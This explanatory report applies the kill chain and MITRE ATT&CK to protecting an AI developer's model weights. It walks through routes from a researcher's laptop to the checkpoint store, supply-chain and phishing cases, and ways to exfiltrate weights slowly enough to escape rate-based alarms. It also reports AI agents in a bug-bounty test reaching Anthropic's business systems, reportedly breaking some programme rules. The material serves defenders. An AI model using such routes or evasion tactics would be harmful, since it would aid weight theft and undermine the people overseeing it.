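# Using the kill chain and MITRE ATT&amp;CK to choose security controls at AI developers

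## How intrusions are described and what an AI developer has to protect

The intrusion kill chain and MITRE ATT&CK are two ways of describing how attackers break into computer networks and what they do once inside. The kill chain divides a break-in into seven stages. ATT&CK is a public catalogue of methods that investigators have seen attackers use, maintained by MITRE, a US non-profit that runs research centres for the government. Security teams in many industries use one or both to decide which controls they need. Controls are technical or organisational safeguards that prevent, detect or limit a step in an attack.

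Companies that train large AI models can use the kill chain and MITRE ATT&CK the same way other organizations do, but they have to protect something a little unusual, the model's weights. These are the learned numbers that hold the model's capabilities, and they are stored in files. Anyone who copies the files has the model without paying to train it and without the restrictions the developer placed on its use.

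### The seven stages

Three analysts at the defence company Lockheed Martin proposed the kill chain in 2011. Hutchins, Cloppert and Amin, in *Intelligence-Driven Computer Network Defense*, took the term from US military doctrine, where it names the steps from finding a target to assessing the damage. They had in mind patient, well-funded groups that return to the same victim for years, and they tried the model out on a 2009 case at their own company. Here are their seven stages, each with an example from an imaginary AI developer:

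1. Reconnaissance: the attacker picks a target and studies it, for instance by reading conference papers to learn who runs the developer's largest training jobs.
2. Weaponization: the attacker packs a remote-access program together with an exploit, meaning code that takes advantage of a software flaw. The package might look like a manuscript for review.
3. Delivery: the package reaches the target, say as an attachment in a researcher's inbox.
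4. Exploitation: the attacker's code runs, because of a software flaw or because a person let it. The researcher opens the manuscript on a laptop that has missed an update.
5. Installation: the attacker leaves a program behind to keep access, so that the laptop is still under outside control the next morning.
6. Command and control: the program contacts a server that the attacker runs, and a person can now steer the laptop by hand.
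7. Actions on objectives: the attacker does what they came to do, such as copying a checkpoint, a saved copy of the model's weights.

Hutchins and his co-authors put both data theft and the movement between machines that leads up to it in the seventh stage of the kill chain. An AI developer's weights are unlikely to be on anyone's laptop, so an intruder's entire route from a compromised laptop to the weights falls within that one stage. The other six stages cover getting in, which suits a defender worried mainly about malicious email but helps much less with protecting the inside of a training cluster. ATT&CK gives far more detail about what intruders do once they are inside.

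### One technique, followed through ATT&CK

MITRE built the first version of ATT&CK in 2013 to label attackers' behaviour during exercises on its own network. It ran the exercises on the assumption that the attacker was already inside, an approach known as "assume breach". *MITRE ATT&CK* (Strom, Applebaum and colleagues, 2018) reports that the public release of May 2015 held 96 techniques under nine tactics, mainly for Windows machines. MITRE has since added Linux, macOS and cloud services, and separate catalogues for phones and industrial control systems. The main catalogue, Enterprise, is the one that matters to an AI developer.

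An entry on session cookies illustrates its structure. When someone logs in to a website, the site usually gives their browser a session cookie, a small piece of data that lets them stay logged in as they move between pages. An attacker who has a copy of the cookie can often impersonate that person.

A tactic is the purpose of an attacker's step. Here the purpose is Lateral Movement, getting from one system to another. A technique is a general way of achieving that purpose. MITRE's *Use Alternate Authentication Material* (2020), numbered T1550, covers attackers who present something a system issued after a successful login instead of a password. It has four sub-techniques, or narrower forms, including Web Session Cookie (T1550.004).

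A procedure is the particular way one attacker used a technique or sub-technique. MITRE lists two for this sub-technique. The group Star Blizzard used cookies captured through phishing to get past multi-factor authentication (a login check that asks for more than a password) on victims' email accounts. APT29 used stolen cookies to reach cloud resources. In ATT&CK, a group is a named set of attackers. The US and UK governments have attributed APT29's part in this case to Russia's foreign intelligence service. A campaign is a connected run of intrusions over a period. MITRE's *SolarWinds Compromise* (2023) covers APT29's activity from August 2019 to January 2021 and links it to several dozen techniques.

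A mitigation is a safeguard that makes a technique harder to use. For the Web Session Cookie sub-technique, MITRE lists only one, which is to set browsers to delete long-lived cookies regularly. This reduces what a thief can find, but it doesn't affect a copy already taken unless the server also ends the session. Neighbouring entries list stronger controls, which a team reading only this sub-technique would miss. For the parent technique, MITRE recommends binding a token to a secret, so that a copy may be useless on another device. MITRE's *Steal Web Session Cookie* (2019), which covers the theft itself, recommends controls that include hardware login keys and rules that admit only trusted devices.

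A detection strategy describes how to notice the technique in use. MITRE's *Detect Use of Stolen Web Session Cookies Across Platforms* (2025) has three analytics, or patterns to look for in named logs: a session with no login before it, a session that appears on a different browser or device, and a session in a desktop office program with no matching login on the machine. The defender has to choose the settings, such as how far back to search for a genuine login or how far apart two logins must be to count as physically impossible travel. Strict settings will cause frequent false alarms when researchers travel, but loosening them makes it easier for a careful intruder to go unnoticed.

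MITRE released version 20 of the catalogue on 13 October 2026. The Enterprise figures in MITRE's *Updates* (2026) compare with those of the April release as follows:

| Enterprise ATT&CK | Version 19 (April 2026) | Version 20 (October 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Tactics | 15 | 15 |
| Techniques | 222 | 227 |
| Sub-techniques | 475 | 479 |
| Groups | 174 | 178 |
| Campaigns | 56 | 57 |
| Mitigations | 44 | 44 |
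| Detection strategies | 697 | 703 |

There is nearly one detection strategy for each of the 706 techniques and sub-techniques. The 44 mitigations have to cover the same list, so they are broad, such as "Audit" and "User Training". Each describes a type of safeguard, and the defender has to choose the specific control.

### The fifteen tactics and the split of April 2026

The tactics are Reconnaissance, Resource Development, Initial Access, Execution, Persistence, Privilege Escalation, Stealth, Defense Impairment, Credential Access, Discovery, Lateral Movement, Collection, Command and Control, Exfiltration, and Impact. Persistence means keeping access to a system, and Impact means manipulating, interrupting or destroying systems and data.

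In April 2026, MITRE split the Defense Evasion tactic into Stealth and Defense Impairment as part of version 19. D3 Security's *MITRE ATT&CK v19 Drops April 28* (2026) says Defense Evasion had become the framework's "most bloated tactic". Stealth now covers attackers who hide and try to make their actions look like normal activity, and Defense Impairment covers attackers who break security tools so that defenders can no longer see what is happening or trust what they see.

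APT29 used both disguise and sabotage in the SolarWinds case. It gave its scheduled tasks names that resembled legitimate Windows ones. It also switched off services belonging to security products and stopped machines from collecting audit logs. To counter disguise, a developer needs a good understanding of normal work on its cluster. Countering sabotage requires logs stored where the cluster's own administrators cannot alter them, and an alarm that sounds when a log stops receiving entries. MITRE lists disabling cloud logs as a separate sub-technique, which is relevant to anyone who trains models on rented machines.

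Defenders had to relabel some of their detection rules after the release, although attackers' behaviour had not changed. *Remap detection rules to MITRE ATT&CK v19*, from the software company Elastic, explains to customers how to find rules that carry the old labels and reassign them. A team that skips this may see gaps on its coverage chart where it has working rules.

### How ATT&CK differs from the kill chain and from ATLAS

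MITRE lays ATT&CK out as a matrix, with tactics as columns and techniques in the cells beneath them. MITRE's *Frequently Asked Questions* explains that tactics have no order and need not all occur in one intrusion, whereas the kill chain consists of ordered phases at a higher level of description. The matrix is therefore not a timeline, though readers easily mistake its left-to-right layout for one. An intruder may steal credentials, move to another machine, steal credentials there and move again, without using any technique under the Impact tactic. The kill chain is useful for working out how far an attacker has got, and ATT&CK for identifying exactly what the attacker did and what would have caught it.

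MITRE keeps a companion catalogue for attacks on AI systems, ATLAS (Adversarial Threat Landscape for AI Systems). It has the same format as ATT&CK but a looser standard of evidence. MITRE bases ATT&CK on observed attacks, but ATLAS also includes realistic demonstrations by red teams, who attack a system with permission to test it (MITRE, 2023). MITRE's *Updates* (2025) introduced a maturity label for each technique, with "Feasible" marking those that have worked in a research or academic setting. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) describes a filter that lets users separate emerging threats from mature ones. A developer should check the label before treating an ATLAS entry as proof that criminals already use the technique.

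ATLAS is also growing much faster, from 66 techniques in September 2025 to 101, under 16 tactics, in the May 2026 data from MITRE (2026). Two of its tactics, AI Model Access and AI Attack Staging, have no counterpart in ATT&CK. Other entries overlap with ATT&CK almost word for word, such as Use Alternate Authentication Material, where the ATLAS version adds that AI services commonly rely on authentication tokens for queries. In the May data, ATLAS still had Defense Evasion as one tactic, so a team using both catalogues had to keep two sets of labels.

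ATT&CK covers most of the techniques involved in stealing weights, because copying a checkpoint out of storage is much like copying any other file. ATLAS is more useful when the attacker works through the model, for example by extracting information through its public interface, or tampers with training data. This division is shifting, since version 20 of ATT&CK added AI-focused techniques. AI developers also use ATT&CK to classify attacks that other people carry out with AI's help, as Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) did at Anthropic in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*.

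### A developer in six parts

Attack techniques are useful to a defender only when matched to particular systems. The AI developer described below is invented and simplified. A real one would have several of each part, some rented from a cloud provider.

| Part | What it does | What an attacker would want from it |
|---|---|---|
| Research laptop | A researcher writes code and starts training runs on it | Live login sessions, saved passwords and keys |
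| Identity provider | Checks logins and issues the sessions that other systems accept | The power to log in as anyone |
| Code repository and build system | Hold source code and turn it into software for the cluster | Training methods, passwords left in code, a way to slip code into trusted software |
| Training cluster | Linked machines, usually with GPUs, that train the models | The access rights of running jobs, weights in memory, free computing power |
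| Checkpoint store | Keeps copies of the weights during and after training | The weights, complete and ready to copy |
| Inference service | Runs finished models for customers | Another copy of the weights, customers' conversations, answers in bulk for training an imitation |

The SolarWinds case provides precedents for attacks on the identity provider, the repository and the build system. APT29 inserted malicious code into the process that built SolarWinds' Orion software. This affected about 18,000 customers, though the US government judged that the group went on to compromise far fewer. APT29 also downloaded source code and stole signing certificates, which it used to forge login tokens and impersonate users. MITRE's entry lists nothing comparable for a training cluster or a checkpoint store, so the lower half of the table is inferred from what those systems hold.

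This report uses one route through this environment as its standard example. The attacker first installs malicious software on the researcher's laptop or lures the researcher to a false login page, and copies the researcher's live session. The attacker then uses that session to access the cluster with the researcher's rights. Training jobs must read and write checkpoints, so the cluster has standing permission to use the checkpoint store, and the attacker uses that permission to reach the weights. Finally, the attacker copies the weights out of the company's network.

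Each step calls for a different defence. Hardware keys and managed devices protect the session at the laptop. At the cluster, changing the researcher's password may not be enough, so the developer needs a way to revoke sessions and tokens directly. MITRE warns in its entry on application access tokens that a session created with a stolen token can last longer than the original credentials. Between the cluster and the store, the developer can watch for one of the patterns MITRE gives for T1550, in which a container (a packaged program that runs separately from others on the same machine) uses cloud credentials although no known scheduling system started it. Where data leaves the store, the developer can limit its destinations and volume. The weights of a large model take up so much space that their transfer is hard to disguise if the developer measures outgoing traffic.

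Other attackers would take other routes. An employee with cluster access doesn't need the laptop step, and someone who has corrupted the build system may never steal a session.

### From the path to a choice of controls

The method for turning all this into decisions has five steps.

1. List the assets. For the invented developer these are the six parts in the table, with a note of who and what can reach each one. The checkpoint store comes first, and anything with permission to read it comes close behind.
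2. Select techniques. Strom and colleagues warn that ATT&CK is no checklist and that covering every technique is unrealistic. The developer picks those that fit its systems and its likely attackers, and Steal Web Session Cookie and Web Session Cookie both qualify.
3. Map controls to the techniques. Published mappings help: the Center for Threat-Informed Defense, a MITRE research centre, has linked Web Session Cookie to controls in NIST SP 800-53, the US government's catalogue of security and privacy controls, including one on the authenticity of sessions. That mapping dates from a much older version of ATT&CK, so the links need checking.
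4. Find the gaps. The developer may have hardware keys for email but an older login page in front of the cluster, or logs of every session that nobody reads.
5. Test. People with permission to do so imitate the path, from a session on a test laptop to a dummy file in the checkpoint store, and the security team finds out which controls stopped them, which raised an alarm and which did neither.

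## Whether breaking one stage stops an intrusion, and which stage to defend

A developer that has mapped the route from a laptop to the checkpoint store still has to decide where on that route to spend most of its money. Hutchins and colleagues favoured the early stages, before an attacker's code runs on any company machine. Their argument of 2011 goes roughly like this:

1. An attacker must get through every stage to reach the objective.
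2. One mitigation that works, at any stage, therefore stops the attempt.
3. Attackers who return to the same victim reuse tools and servers, because replacing everything each time would cost too much.
4. A defender who learns from each attempt, and adds defences faster than the attacker changes methods, therefore gains the advantage.

Hutchins and his co-authors thought an attacker's persistence was a weakness, since every further attempt gives the defender more to recognise. This went against a common view in the field that an attacker needs to succeed only once while a defender has to succeed every time.

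The defender collects indicators, or facts that identify an intrusion, such as a sender's address or the fingerprint of a malicious file. Some are more useful than others. SANS's *Security Intelligence*, an article by a member of the same Lockheed Martin team, compares a forged sender address, which an attacker can easily change, with an open mail server that nobody else uses, which takes some effort to replace. Failed attacks also supply indicators. When a filter blocks an email, Hutchins and colleagues want analysts to work out what the attachment would have installed, because the same program may arrive later by another route.

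An attacker does not always have to pass through every stage in order. The SANS article allows for stages that run in parallel and early stages that happen in a different order. An attacker may also skip some stages. In the standard example, the attacker can steal the researcher's session through a fake login page, without using an exploit or installing anything. A developer that spent its whole budget on blocking malicious attachments would be defending stages that this attacker skips.

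### Six ways to respond

Hutchins and colleagues set out what a defender could do at each stage in a grid of seven stages by six responses. They take the responses from US military doctrine on information operations. The table below gives one entry from the grid for each response, with an equivalent for the invented AI developer.

| Response | Effect on the attacker's step | Entry in the 2011 grid | Equivalent at the AI developer |
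|---|---|---|---|
| Detect | The defender notices it | Audit logs | An alert when an unfamiliar job reads a checkpoint |
| Deny | It cannot happen | A patch for the flaw | A store that refuses requests from outside the cluster |
| Disrupt | It starts and then fails | Antivirus software that scans email in transit | Ending a session when it appears on a second device |
| Degrade | It works slowly or badly | A "tarpit", which slows the attacker's control traffic | A cap on outbound data |
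| Deceive | It misleads the attacker | A honeypot, or decoy system | A decoy checkpoint |
| Destroy | The attacker loses the means to do it | None | None |

The "destroy" column is empty at every stage and will probably stay empty, because a private company generally has no legal right to damage someone else's server.

Hutchins and colleagues also use the stages to measure how close a failed attack came to working. In their illustration, one group makes three attempts over seven months, and all three fail. By the second, the attacker has changed the packaging and the delivery route, and the defences that worked the first time no longer work. By the third, the defenders have working layers from weaponization to command and control. Counting only successful break-ins would hide how close the second attempt came to succeeding. An AI developer could score its own exercises the same way, by counting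 how many further controls would have caught the attacker if the first control had failed.

However, the 2011 grid offers few defenses at the seventh stage, which matters most for protecting model weights. It lists only audit logs, a honeypot and "quality of service", which usually means rationing bandwidth between kinds of traffic. None of these would deny or disrupt an intruder's actions. The entire route from a compromised laptop to the checkpoint store falls within this stage, so a team that copied the grid would have no way to block an intruder already inside its network.

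### Three emails in March 2009

The evidence in the 2011 paper comes from a campaign against Lockheed Martin itself. On 3 March 2009, five people received an email about an aerospace institute's committees that appeared to come from a real employee of the institute. The attached PDF exploited a flaw that Adobe had announced but would not patch for another week. Lockheed Martin's analysts noticed the attachment, took it apart and recorded how the attacker had packed it, the installer inside, the backdoor (a program that keeps access open) and the server it contacted. All five recipients had received similar emails before, so the analysts already had some idea of what to look for.

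An email about a missile defence conference followed a day later, and the defenders blocked it. Its subject, recipients and connecting internet address were new, but the sender, exploit, installer, backdoor and control server were the same.

The email of 23 March looked unrelated. It had a new sender, new recipients and the subject "Celebrities Without Makeup", and its PowerPoint attachment contained an exploit that neither Microsoft nor Lockheed Martin had seen before. Microsoft did not release a patch until 12 May, so prompt updating would not have helped. But the attacker reused the same installer, backdoor and control server, and packed the file by the same method with a different key.

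Hutchins and colleagues report that they stopped the later emails on delivery. Of the delivery details they list for the third email, only the address from which the attacker had connected to the webmail service matched an earlier email, and an attacker can easily change that address. The reused programs and server mattered because they would have given the defenders several more chances to stop the intrusion if the email had got through.

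So a new exploit may not be enough if the attacker reuses the rest of an earlier attack. The case doesn't show how often that happens. Lockheed Martin's own staff chose and described it, it covers three emails in three weeks, and there is no count of the attacks they missed. Lockheed Martin also had earlier emails to compare, which a young AI developer might not have. Attackers who know that defenders look for reuse also have a reason to reuse less.

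### Seven weak stages and one stolen credential

Suppose, for illustration, that each of the seven stages stops 30% of the attempts that reach it, and that success at one stage doesn't affect the chance of success at the next. The chance of getting through all seven is 0.7^7, or about 8%, so seven weak defences together stop about 92% of attempts. But an attacker who makes 20 independent attempts succeeds at least once with probability 1 − (1 − 0.082)^20, or about 82%.

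Suppose that after the first attempt the analysts can recognise a tool the attacker reuses, so that one of the seven stages now stops 90% of attempts instead of 30%. Each later attempt then has about a 1.2% chance of success, and the chance of at least one success in 20 attempts falls to 27%. Most of the defender's advantage here comes from learning, which works only if the defender notices the first attempt and the attacker keeps using the tool.

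The assumption that the stages are independent is harder to justify. A single administrator credential can give access to the laptop, the cluster and the logs. If an attacker can use one stolen credential to bypass five of the seven stages, they have a 49% chance (0.7 × 0.7) of passing the remaining two on each attempt.

| Illustrative case | Chance per attempt | Chance of at least one success in 20 |
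|---|---|---|
| Seven independent stages, each stopping 30% | 8% | 82% |
| One stage stops 90% after the first attempt | 8%, then 1.2% | 27% |
| Stolen credential bypasses five stages | 49% | Over 99.9% |
| Same credential, with a bypassed stage improved to 90% | 49% | Over 99.9% |
| Same credential, with a remaining stage improved to 90% | 7% | 77% |

In the last two rows, the same improvement is worth nothing at a stage that the credential bypasses but a great deal at one that it doesn't. Before spending on a control, a developer should therefore check whether a single stolen administrator account would switch it off. If so, the control adds less protection than its place on a chart suggests, even if it performs well in tests.

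Even in the last row, the attacker has good odds of succeeding over 20 attempts. The defender's real position may be worse, because an intruder who fails at the checkpoint store doesn't have to start again with an email. They can stay on the cluster and try another route. A late control that blocks them without alerting anyone lets them keep trying, so it needs an alarm and someone to respond to it.

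### Starting from the assumption that someone is inside

Defenders who follow the opposing approach, "assume breach", suppose that an attacker already has a foothold, such as a stolen credential. They then ask what the attacker can reach from it, how quickly anyone would notice, and how much the attacker could take in the meantime.

Hutchins and colleagues argued that defenders who look only at what happens after a compromise have fewer indicators to work with, and that an attacker could get past them with just a new backdoor and installer. This is a good objection to cleaning up infected machines by searching for known files, but it applies much less to barriers that don't depend on recognising the attacker. Copying the weights over a network requires reading them and sending them somewhere, whatever tools the thief uses, so a developer can build controls around those two acts without knowing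 who will try.

One such control is to keep fewer copies of the model weights. Weights can accumulate in backups, on test machines and in old project folders, as well as in the checkpoint store and the inference service. Each copy needs its own access rules and logs, and an attacker will prefer the copy with the weakest protections. Deleting extra copies is somewhat inconvenient for researchers, and deleting too many slows recovery from a failed training run.

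Another control is two-person approval. A second employee has to agree before anyone exports weights or gives a new system permission to read them, so one stolen session is not enough to do either. But training jobs read and write checkpoints all day, and nobody can approve each request by hand, so the jobs have standing permission. The attacker in the standard example uses that permission, so the approval rule would not apply unless the developer also required approval for changes to what the jobs run.

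That leaves the limit on outbound data, which still applies when the intruder is using a legitimate job's rights. In May 2025, Anthropic announced in *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* that it had introduced preliminary limits on how fast data can leave the environments that hold its weights, along with two-party authorisation for access to the weights. It reasoned that large weights would take long enough to move through a slow connection for someone to notice. It hoped eventually to set the limits so low that even an attacker deep inside its systems would find it very difficult to steal the weights before being detected. A year earlier, Ryan Greenblatt of the non-profit Redwood Research had discussed a similar cap in *Preventing Model Exfiltration with Upload Limits*.

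### How long it takes to copy a terabyte

A model with 500 billion weights, each stored in two bytes, takes up one terabyte, or a million megabytes (MB). If the developer limits traffic leaving the environment to 1 MB per second, copying the weights out takes about 11.6 days. At 1,000 MB per second, it takes under 17 minutes.

A cap of 1 MB per second on outgoing traffic makes stealing a terabyte take 11.6 days. This gives the defender time to notice the theft but doesn't stop it, so the attacker still gets everything if nobody looks at outgoing traffic for a fortnight. The cap has to apply to the combined traffic of all machines, because a hundred machines sending 1 MB per second each can send a terabyte in 2.8 hours.

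The sums change a good deal with what the attacker takes and how patient they are:

| What the attacker copies | Size | Rate | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full weights | 1 TB | 1 MB per second | 11.6 days |
| Weights rounded to a quarter of the size | 250 GB | 1 MB per second | 2.9 days |
| A smaller model | 20 GB | 1 MB per second | 5.6 hours |
| Full weights, slowly | 1 TB | 0.1 MB per second | 116 days |
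| Training code | 100 MB | 1 MB per second | 100 seconds |
| A password or signing key | A few kilobytes | 1 MB per second | Well under a second |

Rounding a model's weights from 16 bits to 4 usually makes the model somewhat worse, but a thief may accept that. If the thief does the rounding on the developer's own machines, the defender has one more chance to detect the theft. Smaller models are harder to protect, because a developer that sets its cap on outbound data for its flagship may leave a smaller model that can be stolen in an afternoon.

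An attacker who steals the model at a tenth of the cap won't trigger an alarm based on transfer rate, so the developer needs to add up what each job sends to each destination over weeks. The theft would take 116 days at that speed. By then the developer may well have a better model, though the old one could still be worth having.

The cap can't be lower than legitimate traffic requires. Text takes about four bytes per token (the word fragments that models read and write), so 1 MB per second carries about 250,000 tokens a second. That may be enough for a small inference service but not for one with hundreds of millions of users, and images and video need far more. A tight cap therefore suits the training cluster and the checkpoint store better than the inference service, which holds its own copy of the weights. Finished models also have to be transferred to the inference service, and that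 transfer is a natural place to require two-person approval.

The cap does not protect code and secrets, because they can be too small to reach it. A description of a new training method might fit in a chat message. If a rival can rebuild the model from such material, or an intruder can use a stolen key to return as another user, the developer has lost something important before any volume-based alarm could go off.

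### Cathedral's entry into Anthropic's business systems

In October 2026, the security start-up Cathedral disclosed that its AI agents had got into some of Anthropic's internal systems. *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours* (Chowdhary, 2026) reports that Cathedral ran the test under a programme that lets outsiders look for and report flaws. The outer defences failed, but the agents did not reach the model weights.

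Cathedral said the agents took less than 12 hours to find a way in through flaws in other companies' business software, such as sales and administration tools. They reached meeting transcripts, salary and job-offer details, and Slack messages about Anthropic's advanced models. Cathedral's draft report, which the *Washington Post* reviewed, described a serious mismatch between new attack capabilities and the defences around sensitive American technology. Cathedral said it had kept its access to data to a minimum.

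Anthropic confirmed access to a limited set of sales, human resources and IT systems. According to *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours* (Tangermann, 2026), Anthropic said Cathedral had first spent days trying and failing to break into Anthropic's own software. Le Monde Informatique's *Des agents IA accèdent à des données internes d'Anthropic* notes that the 12 hours would then cover only the successful part of the search. Anthropic also said that its monitoring had flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, that it cut off access the same day, and that it had no evidence of anyone else using the flaws.

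According to a Chinese summary of the *Post*'s reporting, 凤凰网's *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司Cathedral称12小时内攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026), the systems held some business contacts and basic user account records, but Anthropic said Cathedral had not accessed customers' conversations, the code of its AI systems or the weights. Anthropic accused Cathedral of overstating the danger to national security, breaking some of the programme's rules and not disclosing everything it had done. Anthropic disabled the affected software until the suppliers confirmed fixes. Alex Stamos, security chief of the AI company Cognition, read the draft at the *Post*'s invitation and judged the problem significant. He thought outside software connected to company systems is a hard problem for everyone, but that Anthropic could have managed it better.

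Cathedral and Anthropic agree on the main fact, that the intruders came in through a supplier. Each has an interest in its own version of events, since Cathedral sells protection against this sort of attack and Anthropic has a reputation to defend.

If Anthropic is right about the failed days, its own software broke the chain, as a mitigation should under the 2011 argument. Cathedral then built another chain through someone else's product. A mitigation stops the attempt that runs into it, but an attacker with time left can look for a route that avoids it. AI agents that search quickly make this easier, which also weakens the assumption that changing methods is too much work.

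The weights were safe, but the press accounts don't show that late controls protected them. The accounts don't mention whether Cathedral tried to reach the weights, and a tester who promises to touch as little data as possible has good reason to stop early. They also don't describe what lay between the business systems and the weights. The weights would have stayed safe if the barrier was strong, if it was weak but nobody tested it, or if Cathedral had no interest in them.

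Anthropic's quick response is better evidence, though incomplete. An outbound limit is meant to slow a theft enough for monitoring to catch it before much is lost. With a cap of 1 MB per second, an intruder who loses access after 24 hours can copy out at most 86 GB, less than a tenth of the terabyte in the example. But Anthropic said only that it had flagged "some" of the activity, and "the same day" doesn't show how long Cathedral had been inside before the first flag.

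The business systems would also have been useful to an attacker with worse intentions. Meeting transcripts and staff records can help identify who has access to a training cluster and what they are working on, which is reconnaissance for a second attempt. The Slack messages about advanced models may have been worth stealing in their own right. A cap sized for a terabyte would not have stopped them from leaving, so that material had no further protection once an attacker was past the outer defences.

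## Entry through researchers' computers and software tools

Cathedral's agents came in through sales and administration software, but someone who wants the model weights would do better to start from a researcher's laptop, because its owner can already start jobs on the training cluster. It is also harder to lock down than a salesperson's laptop. Researchers need to experiment, so they tend to get broad permissions and keep them after a project ends. They install new software packages every week, and each package brings in others. They open notebooks (documents that mix text with code the reader can run) and download models and datasets made by strangers. Many also work with coding agents, AI programs that read files and run commands and often have access to the same passwords and keys as the researcher.

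Researchers are also easy to find, because their papers list their names, employers and often email addresses. ATT&CK lists collecting these details as a technique, Gather Victim Identity Information (T1589), but a developer can do little to prevent it short of stopping its staff from publishing. It is safer to assume that attackers know who runs the large training jobs.

These are the four most likely ways in:

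| Route | ATT&CK entry | What the attacker gains |
|---|---|---|
| Targeted phishing | Phishing (T1566) | A login session, or a program running on the laptop |
| Compromised dependency | Compromise Software Dependencies and Development Tools (T1195.001) | Code running wherever someone installs the package |
| Malicious model or notebook file | User Execution: Malicious File (T1204.002) | Code running with the rights of whoever opened the file |
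| Stolen sessions and keys | Steal Web Session Cookie (T1539), Steal Application Access Token (T1528), Unsecured Credentials (T1552) | Access without a login, often from any machine |

### Phishing aimed at AI staff

In May 2024 the security company Proofpoint described emails to fewer than ten people, all apparently connected to one leading American AI organisation. The sender used a free email account and an AI-themed message to get recipients to open an attached archive, which led to a remote-access program called SugarGh0st. That October, OpenAI reported that the same group, which it suspected of operating from China, had emailed OpenAI staff at their work and personal addresses while posing as a ChatGPT user with a problem. OpenAI said its defences kept the messages out of the work inboxes.

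The pretext was well chosen, since answering strangers' questions about models is part of the job. It would also have got past the sample query in MITRE's *Phishing* (2020). As of April 2025, the query selects emails that fail checks on the sender's domain or carry a suspicious attachment, then scores their subject lines. "Password reset" scores 8, "urgent action required" 7 and "invoice" 6, and a score of 6 or more raises an alert. A question about a chatbot scores zero, and although a developer could add its own phrases, a filter for mentions of AI would flag most of an AI researcher's inbox.

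Phishing is harder to stop when it reaches researchers through their personal accounts. MITRE's *Phishing* has a sub-technique for messages sent through social media and personal webmail (T1566.003), which often have looser security rules than an employer's systems. The developer can't filter these messages and may not see one until a researcher opens it on a work laptop.

Phishing-resistant login stops the form of this attack that uses a fake login page. A hardware key or passkey works only with the website that registered it, so an attacker gets nothing usable from a copy of the page at another address. The six mitigations in that version of the Phishing entry range from antivirus to user training but don't include phishing-resistant login.

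Hardware keys don't stop malicious attachments. MITRE notes that attackers often change a program's icon and file extension to make it look like a document, so the useful control is a managed laptop that blocks unapproved programs, whatever they look like. Keys also do little against "consent phishing", which MITRE lists under malicious links (T1566.002), because the victim logs in properly and then grants an attacker's application access to the account. The developer can prevent this by deciding in advance which applications staff may approve.

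### Two poisoned packages

PyTorch, a widely used library for training models, publishes a nightly build of its newest code. In December 2022, somebody uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public store for Python packages, under the same name as a component that PyTorch kept on its own server. The standard installer preferred the PyPI copy. PyTorch's maintainers warned everyone who had installed the nightly build on Linux with that installer between 25 and 30 December. Stable releases were unaffected. The malicious package collected system details, login keys and up to 1,000 files from the user's home directory. According to press reports, it was downloaded more than 2,300 times, though not every download necessarily compromised a computer.

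The LiteLLM compromise of March 2026 was faster and probably did more damage. LiteLLM gives programs a single way to call models from many companies, so a machine that runs it is likely to hold access keys for several of them. According to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), an attacker uploaded two malicious versions directly to PyPI on 24 March, bypassing the project's normal release process. They stayed up for about 40 minutes before PyPI quarantined them. The malware looked for cloud credentials, login keys, database passwords and tokens for Kubernetes, which many companies use to manage clusters. It encrypted what it found and sent it to a web address resembling LiteLLM's own.

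The attack spread widely in only 40 minutes. *LiteLLM AI Supply Chain Attack Exposes 2,500+ Organizations Worldwide* (2026), an AI-generated summary in the OECD's incident monitor, reports 434,000 affected software pipelines. That is about 170 per organisation, which suggests that automated builds accounted for most of the installations. The figures cover many industries and count exposure, not proven theft. For an AI company, exposure had much the same practical effect as theft, because LiteLLM told anyone who had run either version to treat every credential on the machine as stolen and replace it.

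LiteLLM believes that the attack began with Trivy, the vulnerability scanner in its build system. BoostSecurity's *TeamPCP Compromises LiteLLM* traces the attacks on both Trivy and LiteLLM to a group called TeamPCP, which had released a malicious version of Trivy on 19 March. The group had also altered 75 of the 76 version tags on the component that runs Trivy in automated builds. A tag can be changed to point to different code, while a commit hash identifies one exact version. MITRE's *Supply Chain Compromise* recommends using hashes for such components. A project that had pinned the component to the hash of a clean version would not have picked up the altered code through a tag.

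### What would have kept LiteLLM's malware out

Users of LiteLLM's official container image did not get the bad releases because the image pins its dependencies, an ordinary precaution that means naming exact versions instead of fetching the latest. People who installed LiteLLM without naming a version were exposed. So were people who had never chosen to install it, because another tool, such as an agent framework, could have installed it as a dependency.

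A vetted package mirror applies the same precaution to a whole company. Researchers install packages from an internal store, which adds new releases only after checks or a delay. A one-day delay would have kept out the LiteLLM malware but not the PyTorch package, which was available for about five days. A week's delay would have kept out both, provided the mirror did not fall back on PyPI for package names it already had. Urgent security fixes need to be admitted sooner.

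But a delay works only if somebody else finds the malware in the meantime, and with LiteLLM that was partly luck. Trend Micro's *Your AI Stack Just Handed Over Your Root Keys* explains that a bug made the malware start copies of itself endlessly, which crashed machines and drew attention to it. Malware without that bug might have stayed hidden for longer than a week's delay. Callum McMahon, who reported the malware to PyPI, used Anthropic's Claude to help confirm his finding. Willison (2026) quotes the exchange, in which Claude found the malicious file in a fresh download inside an isolated container.

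For detection, MITRE suggests looking for a sequence in which a package manager downloads something, new files appear, the files run for the first time, and the machine contacts an unfamiliar address. Legitimate research packages routinely do the first three, so the fourth is the most useful sign. Someone skimming logs could easily have mistaken the false LiteLLM address for a real one, but a list of permitted destinations would have blocked it automatically. Domain-name lookups need their own restrictions, because the PyTorch malware sent its data out inside them.

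### Models, notebooks and datasets that run code

Many older model files use pickle, a Python format that can contain code as well as data. Loading such a file can run any code its maker put in it. The defender may see a Python process start another program or open a network connection just after reading a model file. Loading weights shouldn't normally require either.

The best control is to switch to a file format with no place for executable code, such as Safetensors from the AI company Hugging Face, which stores only the model's numbers and a description of their layout. Since version 2.6, released in early 2025, PyTorch has also limited by default what it will load from a pickle file. Neither measure helps with a model that comes with its own Python code or a dataset with a loading script. Researchers should open those on an isolated development machine, with no company credentials or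 connection to the cluster. A safe format also doesn't help detect whether someone has trained the model to misbehave.

Notebooks are harder to secure because their purpose is to run code. A researcher who runs every cell in a stranger's notebook is running a program that the stranger wrote. Isolation is again the main defense.

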